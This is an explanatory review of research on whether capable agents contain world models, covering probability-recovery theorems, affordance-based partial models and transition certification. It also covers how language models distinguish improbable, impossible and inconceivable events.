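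| Random steps in training | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for them. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities fairly well from agents that rarely failed on average. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals at a fixed average failure rate of 0.04, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound does for agents that meet the theorem's worst-case condition.

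Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Nayebi proves a bound on the average error for agents whose failure rate is low only on average over a set of such bets. Part of the bound depends on the average failure rate and does not shrink as the number of attempts grows, so deeper goals alone cannot make the guaranteed error arbitrarily small.

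The table shows a similar minimum error: for the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the algorithm. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give about 100 observations of each pair, and with that many observations, the measured frequency of an outcome with probability 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average. The algorithm seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

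That comparison is valid only if the reported average excludes impossible outcomes. The paper describes it as an average over all combinations of state, action and outcome. But two probability distributions over 20 states can differ by at most 0.1 per state on average, and the least experienced agents exceeded that limit, with an error of 0.155 even at depth 600. If the average does exclude impossible outcomes, the experiment does not show how well the method identifies them.

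The experiment also tests only the extraction algorithm, because the researchers had built a world model into these agents. Running the algorithm on agents without a separate model would be more informative. Richens and colleagues suggest trying it on existing networks that accept goals written in the same logical notation.

### The world's probabilities or the agent's

Suppose someone has replaced the lock with a stiffer one, so p is now 0.3, but the robot still acts as if p were 0.6. In bets with ten attempts, it switches at k = 6. An observer who applies Theorem 1 therefore estimates p at 0.6, which matches the robot's judgement but not the true value of p.

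The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes an agent that succeeds in the real environment. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs, like this robot, does not meet that condition. At k = 5, the robot flashes, betting on more than five openings, which has a probability of 0.047. Beeping would have given it a 0.953 chance of success, so its failure rate on that goal is about 95%.

To recover the agent's own beliefs, an observer must assume, as Richens and colleagues do, that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the environment, rather than in the environment itself. The algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but the algorithm now recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is accurate. For the robot with the stiff lock, the right answer is then 0.6.

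This reading assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so the result cannot count as evidence that the agent has one. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about classical theorems in decision theory, which assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms. It may be possible to assign a specific world model and set of preferences even to a policy that picks its actions at random.

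The inferred probability also depends on how well the agent reasons from its beliefs. A robot that correctly takes p to be 0.3 but is bad at arithmetic might switch at k = 5, and an observer would then infer that it takes p to be 0.5.

Researchers who study people have made the same assumption. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, 2018) treats people's mistakes as sensible actions given false beliefs about how their actions affect the environment. The method estimates those beliefs from behaviour and uses them to infer what the person was trying to do. In simulations and a user study with 12 participants, this modelled people's intentions more accurately. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovered both the beliefs and the rewards of simulated agents that foraged for food under wrong assumptions. These methods have to infer goals as well as beliefs, whereas Richens and colleagues know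 the goal because they set it.

### A model that the agent may not use

Theorem 1 proves that a competent agent's policy contains a world model, in the sense that someone can compute the transition probabilities from the policy. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses this model, for example whether it uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

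Suppose an engineer calculates the best bets in advance and gives the robot a list of them, "flash for k = 0, 1 and 2, beep for anything higher". The robot would bet perfectly on ten attempts, and we could infer from its choices that p is between 0.259 and 0.355. The list counts as an implicit model of the lock, but the robot never predicts what turning the key will do. Researchers would still need probes and interventions to find out whether an agent computes its choices from an internal estimate of p.

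Nayebi points out that even a perfect set of transition probabilities does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose that the robot's key and its keycard each open a door 80% of the time, and the key has just failed. The card would have failed too if they both fail on the same occasions, because the bolt is stuck, but it would have worked if they fail on different ones. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

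### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

Many learned agents choose their actions partly at random, and few see the complete state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to both cases, under certain conditions.

An agent that randomises can hedge. If it flashes half the time and beeps half the time, it wins half its bets, whatever p is. The best possible chance is never above 1, so this agent's failure rate is at most one half, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half. The agent then has to favour the better side whenever the two sides are far enough apart, and the observer looks for the point where the more frequent first action changes. With n attempts, the error is at most

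√[2p(1 − p)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

With p = 0.3, 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.020, compared with 0.015 for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. So an agent that acts at random can do well with a less accurate model of its environment, but not without any model.

Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. Written out in full, the original goal for ten attempts divides all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures between the two sides. The simpler goals contain only two sequences, a run of r successes and a run of s failures, and an optimal agent prefers the successes when pʳ is greater than (1 − p)ˢ. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general 1/√n bound. However, these bets are worse at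 separating rare events from impossible ones. With runs of up to ten, an optimal agent treats every p below about 0.165 like zero, and detecting a one-in-a-thousand chance takes a run of about 6,900 failures.

Cifuentes proves that the choices of an agent that cannot see its full surroundings still reveal p if the agent is nearly optimal at the bets, with the same error bound as for agents that randomise. Suppose the robot's camera is broken and every place looks the same to it. Because every state is reachable from every other and there is no deadline, the robot can move at random and will eventually turn the key at the door as often as the goal requires. It could win the bet without ever finding out that it had won. The only decision that requires any knowledge is whether to beep or flash, and for that the robot needs p.

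This depends on goals that refer to the true state of the environment, such as whether the door is really open. A robot that cannot see the door would have to learn p from feedback on whether it had achieved its goals. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, since random movement would then no longer be optimal.

If the goals refer only to what the robot observes, the guarantee fails. For example, when all observations are the same, the robot can be optimal without knowing anything about p. Nayebi points out that, more generally, several hidden states may produce the same observation, so the chance of winning a bet is a mixture of the chances in each of them, and environments with different hidden workings can lead to identical behaviour. Nayebi proves that a competent agent must still remember enough to tell apart histories that lead to different predictions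 about what it will observe. Cifuentes leaves open which individual transition probabilities one could still recover from such an agent.

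## Agents that model only part of their environment

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot arm to introduce agents that plan with a model of only some states and actions. The arm has a ready-made command, "pick up the block", which works when its hand is next to the block. If the hand is across the room, the gripper closes on air. The agent needs to predict where the command works and what follows when it does, but it doesn't need an accurate prediction of what the fingers do in empty air.

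The theorem that recovers transition probabilities from an agent's bets assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth. Few agents meet this condition in a large environment. They know some transitions well and others badly or not at all, so an examiner has to find out how well the agent knows each one.

### Intents, affordances and partial models

The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" in 1977 for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines affordances mathematically for learned agents.

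They start from what an action is supposed to achieve. An intent assigns to each state the probability distribution over next states that the action should produce there. To compare it with the distribution that the action really produces, they use the total variation distance

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. An action satisfies its intent to degree ε in a state if the distance in that state is at most ε. An affordance is a state-action pair that meets this condition.

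Suppose a grasp beside the block works nine times in ten, and the intent is that it always works. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The grasp never works from across the room, so the distance there is 1. At ε = 0.2, only the grasp beside the block is an affordance. At ε = 0.05 neither grasp is, and at ε = 1 every action is an affordance in every state.

This definition of affordances does not depend on rewards. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed and would be worse off for drinking it. It separates what an agent can do from what it has reason to do, a distinction that is hard to draw by watching the agent's choices. But the definition covers only effects that somebody has specified. A robot arm can easily sweep a block off the table, yet if no intent describes that result, the set of affordances won't include it.

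In this theory, a partial model predicts next states only for the state-action pairs in the affordance set. The planner treats all other pairs as impossible, including a grasp that fell just short of the threshold.

### What it costs to leave actions out

A model of fewer actions takes less data to learn. Khetarpal and colleagues put a limit on the reward an agent can lose by planning with a partial model learned from limited data instead of acting optimally:

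loss ≤ [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] · (2γε + √[ log(2|AF||Π| / η) / 2n ])

Rmax is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. n is the amount of data, |AF| is the number of pairs in the affordance set, and |Π| is roughly the number of policies that could be optimal under some model of those pairs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − η.

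The square root is smaller when the agent models fewer actions. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are at most 4¹⁰⁰ policies. If only two actions per state are affordances, at most 2¹⁰⁰ policies remain, and for η = 0.05 the square root falls by about 27%. An agent that modelled all four actions would need 1.9 times as much data to get the same reduction.

The set may exclude a useful action, and the formula does not bound the resulting loss well. Suppose an arm can either wait or try a grasp that works half the time, and it earns 1 at every step once it holds the block. With γ = 0.9, trying until it succeeds is worth about 8.2. At ε = 0.001, only waiting is an affordance, so the arm waits forever and earns nothing. With that ε and unlimited data, the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.36, but the actual loss is about 8.2. If ε is instead the largest mismatch over all pairs, including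 excluded ones, as in an earlier theorem in the paper, it is 0.5 and the bound is 180. That bound is correct but uninformative, because no policy can earn more than 10.

The experiments give better evidence of the trade-off. An agent learned a partial model from random walks of ten steps on a 19 × 19 grid, where the chance that a move succeeds varied from 0.1 to 1. With 25 to 200 walks, its loss was lowest at an intermediate threshold. A strict threshold ruled out moves the agent needed, while a lenient one made it rely on predictions based on very little data. With more walks, larger affordance sets worked better. Affordances also made planning much faster, especially on grids larger than 15 × 15.

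In those tests the researchers supplied the affordance set. They also trained a classifier to learn one, using a function that checks whether a move achieved an intent. The agent lived in a box with an impassable wall across it, and the classifier predicted whether a push would move it left, right, up or down. The researchers trained a second network to predict the agent's next position, using only moves that the classifier predicted would achieve some intent. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on every move.

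Both kinds of model reached a similar training error. The team then tried a push of 0.75, although no push in training had exceeded 0.5. When the push was directed at the wall, ordinary models either predicted that the agent would pass through or spread their prediction along the wall. The classifier judged that the push would achieve nothing, so the partial model never had to make a prediction. For the same push away from the wall, all five partial models predicted reasonable positions, but only one of the five ordinary models did. The partial models had an easier task, since they could add the push to the old position and leave walls to the classifier. This design also makes the judgement about the wall easy to examine, because it is the output of a separate component and can be read without a probe.

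### A language model that lists the possible actions

Writing a function to check every intent is impractical for a robot that handles objects. In the 2026 study, Khetarpal and colleagues instead used a pretrained language model to list the actions that can succeed and to predict their results.

The tests used a simulated table with three, five or seven coloured blocks, and the instruction was to move the blocks close to each other. The arm already had routines for moving a block to given coordinates, so the planner only had to choose among these. The language model received a text description of the table and four rules. Under one rule, a block could be moved only if its colour was present and nothing was on top of it. The other three covered where a block could go. (The paper calls these rules intents, but they describe when an action is allowed rather than what it should achieve.) The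 model returned a list of actions and, with the help of four worked examples, predicted the state that each action would lead to.

A search program used the list to plan. From the current state of the table it ran four simulations. Each one added an unvisited state to a tree of possible futures and continued with random actions, to a depth of at most ten, in search of a state with a reward of 10. The simulator supplied the rewards. With the partial model, the search tried only actions on the list. The baseline, a "full model", used the same language model to predict the result of any action. A third version received a correct list of affordances from a program. The results for three blocks are averages over four runs:

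| Method | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model with correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The full model never found a rewarding state within its budget. The partial model usually did, and it completed the task, but it made slightly more calls to the language model. Only the correct list reduced the number of calls. The language model's own lists were evidently fairly inaccurate, since with a correct list the arm finished in two steps instead of five.

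With five blocks, the arm earned an average of 1.56 when it followed the partial model's search and 0.79 when it followed the full model's. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84. The average scores of the seven-block search trees, 0.02 and −0.01, were too close to tell apart, given standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.06.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of leaving actions out. As the paper describes the three-block task, only the partial model has the rules in its prompt. Those rules contain useful information about blocks, which may account for some of the gain.

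The team also tested how much harm an inaccurate list does. They varied the list's accuracy and replaced the language model's predictions with the simulator, so the search always used the true result of an action. Inaccurate lists still made the arm fail badly when the search budget was small.

An agent that tries only the actions on a list can't complete a task that needs an action missing from the list, however long it searches. Suppose there are 20 actions, four of them are on the list, and only one sequence of five actions completes the task. Trying random sequences of all 20 actions takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. Trying random sequences of the four listed actions takes 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts on average if the list includes every action in the correct sequence, and never succeeds if it doesn't.

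Khetarpal and colleagues propose a search that sometimes tries unlisted actions and adapts how often it does so. They prove that it needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as a search that tries unlisted actions at the best fixed rate, where L is the length of the sequence. For L = 5 the factor is about 35, so the guarantee is about 36,000 attempts if the list is complete. If one of the five actions is missing, a search at the best fixed rate takes 50,000 attempts on average, and the guarantee is about 1.8 million, which is poor but still below 3.2 million. In the tabletop experiments, the search tried only listed actions.

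The same paper adapts the theorem about bets to agents of this kind. If an agent is usually competent at goals built from its affordances, and its lapses on different goals are independent, an observer can recover the transition probabilities of those actions from its choices. The theorem gives no guarantee about other actions, so an agent that plans well can still be wrong about them.

### Why one failure rate for all goals is too much to ask

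Lu and colleagues argue that an examiner cannot use a single failure rate for all goals to tell which transitions a particular agent models correctly. The agent's worst goal determines that rate, and that goal may depend on a transition the agent never needs for its work.

Their proof that a suboptimal agent without memory cannot keep to a fixed failure rate at every depth relies on repetition. Suppose a robot arm achieves some goal 95% as often as the best policy would. The examiner asks it to achieve the goal and return to the start 20 times in a row. Even if it returns to the start perfectly, its success rate relative to the best policy falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 repetitions, it falls below 5%.

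The earlier theorem assumes that the agent maintains a given failure rate only on goals up to a fixed depth. But precise estimates require deep goals, and the rate is hardest to maintain on those.

### Certifying one transition

Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on the probability of that transition.

Take the grasp beside the block, and let p be the probability that it puts the block in the gripper. After each attempt, the arm returns to the same starting position. The examiner offers two ways to win, and as in the delivery robot's bets, the first action commits the arm to one of them:

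- beep, and then succeed in exactly r of n grasps
- flash a light, and then succeed in exactly r + 1 of n grasps.

The delivery robot chose between "at most k" and "more than k" successes, whereas this arm chooses between neighbouring counts. The chance of r + 1 successes divided by the chance of r successes is

[(n − r) / (r + 1)] · [p / (1 − p)]

An optimal arm flashes when this ratio is above 1, that is, when p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). As the examiner raises r, the arm switches from flashing to beeping. If it first beeps at r*, then p lies between r*/(n + 1) and (r* + 1)/(n + 1), and the estimate of p is the midpoint, (r* + 0.5)/(n + 1).

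For an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on these goals, where δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + [δ / (1 − 2δ)] · p(1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.5, n = 20 and δ = 0.05. The probability of exactly ten successes is 0.176, and the probabilities of exactly nine and exactly eleven are each 0.160. An optimal arm flashes at r = 9 and beeps at r = 10, so the estimate is 10.5/21 = 0.5. An arm with a 5% failure rate must make the same two choices, because 0.160 is less than 95% of 0.176. The error bound is 0.026 + 0.014, or about 0.040.

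In the earlier uniform theorem, n is the goal depth. Twenty attempts make a goal of depth 41, for which that theorem gives a bound of 0.115 with the same δ and p, so the new bound is nearly three times tighter. Using n = 20 in the earlier theorem would give about 0.166 and make the new bound appear four times tighter.

This bound's first term shrinks as n grows, but its second term stays the same. An arm that may fall 5% short of the best can choose the wrong side whenever two neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, however many attempts it makes. With these values of δ and p, the uniform bound becomes the smaller of the two beyond about 1,300 attempts.

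### An examiner who already knows the answer

The published algorithm takes the true value of p as an input. It computes a range for p from the agent's choices, allowing for δ, and certifies the transition only if the true value falls within that range. For the arm with n = 20 and δ = 0.05, the range is 0.463 to 0.537.

Suppose the gripper has become slippery and p is now 0.3, but the arm still bets as if p were 0.5. Its choices don't change, so the range doesn't either. Because 0.3 lies outside that range, the algorithm issues no certificate and returns no estimate. An examiner can therefore use the algorithm to certify something they already know, but not to find out what the agent believes.

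Lu and colleagues point out that the estimate comes from the agent's choices alone and that only the check requires the true value. An examiner could therefore work out 10.5/21 without knowing p, but without the check would have no guarantee that this number is close to the truth. To take it as the arm's belief, the examiner would have to assume that the arm bets well according to its own model. Lu and colleagues present their method as an audit, for settings where a simulator or recorded data can supply the true probabilities.

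The limitation is clearest for impossible transitions. If the true value is 0, the algorithm switches to bets on "at most k" and "more than k" successes. An agent passes if it beeps every time, and the algorithm then reports an estimate of exactly 0, the value the examiner put in. But as with the delivery robot's bets, an agent that thinks success is merely very unlikely would also beep every time, so the certificate doesn't show that the agent judges the transition impossible.

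Lu and colleagues tried the method on ten agents, each trained on 4,000 random steps in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They tested 100 transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With δ = 0.01, 26.0% of transitions passed at n = 25 and 3.2% at n = 400. With δ = 0.15, the shares were 53.5% and 35.0%. Estimates were much more accurate for transitions that passed than for the rest, but this is almost inevitable because the check passes a transition only when its true value agrees with the agent's choices.

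In a maze with 625 squares, the team placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it kept running into walls and got stuck in loops. These results are consistent with the certificates being useful, but two tasks are too few to show how well certificates predict success.

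### What follows when there is no certificate

We can infer very little about an agent's model from its bad choices, because they may come from bad planning instead. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about uncertified transitions, but they do give a theorem about how far behaviour alone can mislead an observer.

The theorem concerns an agent whose failure rate is above some value γ on every goal in a set. Now imagine a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent, with a failure rate of at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent might infer that world from its behaviour. For at least one action in one state, the outcomes in that world must differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of more than

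(γ − δ)B / [(2 − δ)n]

Here B is the best possible chance of achieving the goal in the real world, and n is the goal depth. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, B = 0.8 and n = 20, the minimum difference is 0.009. So the inferred world must be wrong somewhere, but the theorem does not show where, and the error it guarantees may be tiny.

The paper also claims that one can always construct such a world. Its proof assumes this without showing it, and the claim is false for some goals. For example, if the goal is to beep now and the agent flashes instead, the agent fails in every world.

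### Missing, wrong and unused

Suppose an arm never lifts the red block, although nothing is on top of it and lifting it would complete the task. Its model may have any of three gaps. (A missing tool is another matter, because the agent's model may then be complete and the action itself unavailable.)

The arm may never have represented what happens when it lifts the red block, perhaps because it never tried lifting it or because the person who wrote its intents forgot about that block. In that case, offering a larger reward will not change what the arm does, but adding the action to its list might. The tabletop search has the same gap whenever the language model omits an action that would work.

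A transition that an agent never represented can also look like a belief. In the experiment with ten agents, Lu and colleagues gave every outcome of an action the same probability if an agent had never tried that action. With 20 states, that is 0.05 for each outcome. If the agent then planned with these numbers, an examiner would infer from its bets that it expected the outcome one time in twenty. The examiner would need to look at how the agent got this number to distinguish it from an estimate based on hundreds of attempts.

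Alternatively, the arm may represent the transition wrongly. It might predict that the red block will slip from the gripper, just as the ordinary models in the box predicted that the agent would pass through the wall. An examiner can compare this definite prediction with what actually happens. More experience with the red block should correct the prediction if the arm tries the lift often enough despite predicting failure.

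Finally, the arm may represent the transition correctly without using that representation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn a good model but plan so badly that their procedure fails to recover the model, though a probe might. If a probe shows that the arm encodes the lift as successful, but changing that information does not change the arm's choices, the fault probably lies in how the arm chooses, and more experience with the block is unlikely to help. A certificate cannot rule this out because it depends only on the first action in each bet, so an arm could beep and flash correctly in all 20 bets and still leave the red block on the table.

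## Impossible and improbable events in language models

Researchers could check the judgements of the Othello, taxi and Sokoban networks against known rules or a map. Language models process descriptions of all kinds of events, from baking a cake to levitating a feather, and nobody has a complete set of rules for those. Researchers studying these models' judgements have borrowed their method from psychologists who study children.

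Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. The answers are informative because they depend on what each person believes about the world. A child who says that applesauce can't turn back into an apple has some idea of which changes can be reversed, even if she could not state it.

### Why young children rule out onion juice

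Children of all ages agreed with the adults that nobody could walk through a brick wall. But the 4- to 6-year-olds also mostly denied that a person could drink onion juice, keep a pet zebra or grow a beard down to their toes. Eight-year-olds accepted more of these events, but still far fewer than adults did. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews many replications, including some with children in China and Iran.

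Low probability alone doesn't explain the denials. Young children generally understand that someone who draws without looking from a bag of ten blue marbles and one red one could get the red marble. Precedent seems to matter more. Children are readier to accept a pet zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. An explanation of how a juicer works helped persuade them that a person could drink cauliflower juice when the example was pickle juice, but not when it was apple juice. Many younger children also deny that anyone can wear pyjamas to school or lie to a parent, so they partly confuse what is possible with what is allowed. Adults become more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they have to answer quickly.

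A child who says "no" to both onion juice and the brick wall may still distinguish them. When preschoolers hear about one improbable and one impossible event and have to pick the one that can happen, they pick correctly. *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) found that, among 335 two- and three-year-olds, impossible events affected learning differently from nearly identical events that were only improbable. Whether children appear to distinguish the two therefore depends on how they are tested, and the same is true of language models.

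### Chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday

Recent work sorts descriptions of events into four modal categories:

| Category | What it covers | Chilling a drink using ... |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | events that are possible and commonplace | ice |
| Improbable | events that are possible but unusual | snow |
| Impossible | events that break a law of nature, though one can imagine a world with other laws where they happen | fire |
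| Inconceivable | descriptions whose parts do not fit together, so that no world could contain the event | yesterday |

For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases like this one. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into the categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. A separate group of 50 people used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to rate how likely each event was.

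| Researchers' category | Answers that agreed with it | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Participants called 36% of the improbable events probable and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense. Some labels are debatable. The researchers count baking a cake in an air fryer as improbable and washing your hair with a rainbow as impossible, although they acknowledge that a rainbow may be the wrong kind of thing to wash with.

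The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, yet people usually told the two apart when sorting, so they can't have been sorting by these ratings alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that an inconceivable phrase may cause something like a type error in a computer program. A program for square roots can evaluate the root of 45 but rejects the root of "dog" before any calculation starts. The researchers also allow that people may distinguish finer degrees of unlikelihood than this task brought out. A slider could easily hide these differences, because someone who gives one event a one-in-a-million chance and another no chance will leave the slider at the bottom both times. Similarly, a robot making ten-attempt bets treats a rare transition like an impossible one.

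The researchers then looked at language models. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. From these probabilities one can calculate the surprisal of an ending c after an opening p:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

If a model gives "ice" a probability of 0.2 after "chilling a drink using", and "snow" a probability of 0.01, their surprisals are 1.6 and 4.6 with natural logarithms. For endings of several tokens, Hu and colleagues averaged the surprisal over the tokens so that length alone would not make an ending look less likely.

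Average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings in all five networks tested, which came from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and had between 124 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Word frequency doesn't explain this, because the inconceivable endings were the more common phrases in ordinary text, which should have lowered their surprisal. A program that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories at all.

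### A cure discovered by a medication

*Shades of Zero* suggests that one could read a model's possibility judgements from its probabilities. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found sentences where this fails badly. They tested 35 base models, which are trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. In a typical set, each sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with one of five words.

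"Doctor" is the usual ending. "Patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, while "medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything. Of these four, only "patient" and "medication" are closely related to the sentence's topic, disease. Each model received two versions of the sentence and was counted as correct if it assigned the higher probability to the possible one.

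The models did well when the possible ending was "doctor", though somewhat less well when the impossible alternative was related to the topic. They did worst when they had to rank the possible but odd "guest" above the impossible "medication". On the 154 such English pairs, every model scored at or below chance, ranking the impossible sentence higher at least half the time. Models trained on Mandarin also scored at or below chance on 57 Mandarin pairs, which might contrast the odd "the student hung the math problem" with the impossible "the student baffled the math problem".

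The team tested ten sizes of one model family, Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. The models generally improved on the other comparisons as training went on, but they never rose above chance on "guest" against "medication", and the larger ones if anything got worse.

By the definitions in the table of categories, these "impossible" sentences are inconceivable, because a medication cannot discover anything in any world. Later researchers reused the same English sentences under that label. The models therefore failed to separate improbable sentences from inconceivable ones, which are further apart than improbable and impossible ones, and a related word was enough to reverse even this larger difference.

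### What goes into the probability of a sentence

The two sets of results are compatible if several factors affect a sentence's probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a word's surprisal rises by 2 if the event it describes is unusual, by a further 3 if the event is impossible, and by 4 if the word is unrelated to the topic.

| Ending | Unusual | Impossible | Unrelated | Added surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
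| doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| patient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| medication | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| guest | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| stamp | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

This imaginary model penalises every impossible ending. It correctly prefers "doctor" and "patient" to both impossible words, and "guest" to "stamp". It prefers "medication" to "guest" only because its penalty for being off topic is larger than its penalty for being impossible. An experimenter who saw only this last comparison might conclude that the model had no information about possibility. One who compared averages over many phrases, without setting topic against possibility, would see the penalty of 3 and conclude that probabilities reveal the category. Michaelov and colleagues designed their pairs to set topic against possibility, and Hu and colleagues did not.

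In a further analysis of the English pairs, Michaelov and colleagues confirmed that relatedness and typicality each affected accuracy after controlling for the other. Word frequency, which they had not balanced, also affected accuracy.

Several other things influence the probability of a sentence. People often don't mention ordinary events, so unusual ones appear more often in text than in life. Much text is also fiction. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his "fire-breathing ...", where "dragon" is an excellent prediction although dragons don't exist. Metaphor matters too, because a writer can sensibly say that a singer bathed in applause, which is impossible if taken literally.

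Other studies of language have found similar problems. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) found that differences in probability do not reliably show whether a model represents a sentence as grammatical. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used Turkish sentences with two possible readings, comparable to "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", where either person could be on the balcony. When world knowledge made one reading more plausible, native speakers chose it 38.9 percentage points more often. The probabilities of three language models shifted by smaller amounts and less consistently, and one model's shifted toward the less plausible reading.

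In ordinary text, a low sentence probability can mean that the event is impossible, that it is too dull to mention, or that a writer would have worded it differently. Random Othello games avoid this problem because every legal move is equally likely.

### Subtracting one sentence from another

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for modal categories in the activations. Their method needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the words that change the category, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer". They took the pairs from the 70 sets in *Shades of Zero*.

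The model reads each sentence separately. The researchers record its activations at the final full stop, when it has read the whole sentence, and subtract those for the impossible sentence from those for the probable one. They do the same for all the other pairs and average the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the activations for the two sentences of a pair, and v is what they call a modal difference vector. To classify two new sentences, they project each sentence's activations onto v by multiplying them by the matching numbers in v and adding up the products. They classify the sentence with the larger result as the more probable one.

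A made-up model with three activations shows what each step does.

| Pair | Probable sentence | Impossible sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake: oven, freezer | (3, 5, 2) | (1, 4, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Drink: ice, fire | (4, 1, 7) | (2, 2, 7) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Average | | | (2, 0, 0) |

The third number depends only on the topic, so subtraction removes it. The second reflects the particular words and cancels in the average. Only the first number remains, and it is higher for the probable sentence in both pairs. Two new sentences about washing hair, one with shampoo and one with a rainbow, have activations of (5, 3, 4) and (2, 6, 4). Their projections are 10 and 4, so the method correctly identifies the shampoo sentence as the more probable one. In a real network, the unwanted differences cancel only approximately.

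Lepori and colleagues built a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories. They chose each vector's layer by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the sentence pairs, building the vector from the rest and checking how well it classified the pairs set aside.

Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If the impossible ending was less related to the topic in nearly every pair, v would also measure relatedness, and the method would have the same weakness as sentence probability. The vectors therefore needed to be tested on sentences whose impossible endings were at least as related to the topic as the possible ones.

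### What the vectors can tell apart

The researchers applied the vectors to three other collections of sentences. The first contains biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings, whereas the impossible sentences used to derive the vectors broke physical laws. The second contains pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The third is the English collection that Michaelov and colleagues had used.

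In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and in some cases far better. They also outperformed random directions and the directions along which the model's activations vary most. The results on related words show that a model can encode a distinction that its sentence probabilities obscure. On pairs like "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope", probability was systematically misleading, while the vectors reliably picked out the inconceivable sentence.

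Below 2 billion parameters the vectors worked less well, and for probable against inconceivable sentences, probability was the better guide. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from only eleven models. Of the six smaller ones, four belong to the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019 and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. The larger ones are all much newer and saw far more text, so size, age and training data largely change together. (Two of the small models are from newer families, which does suggest that size plays some part.)

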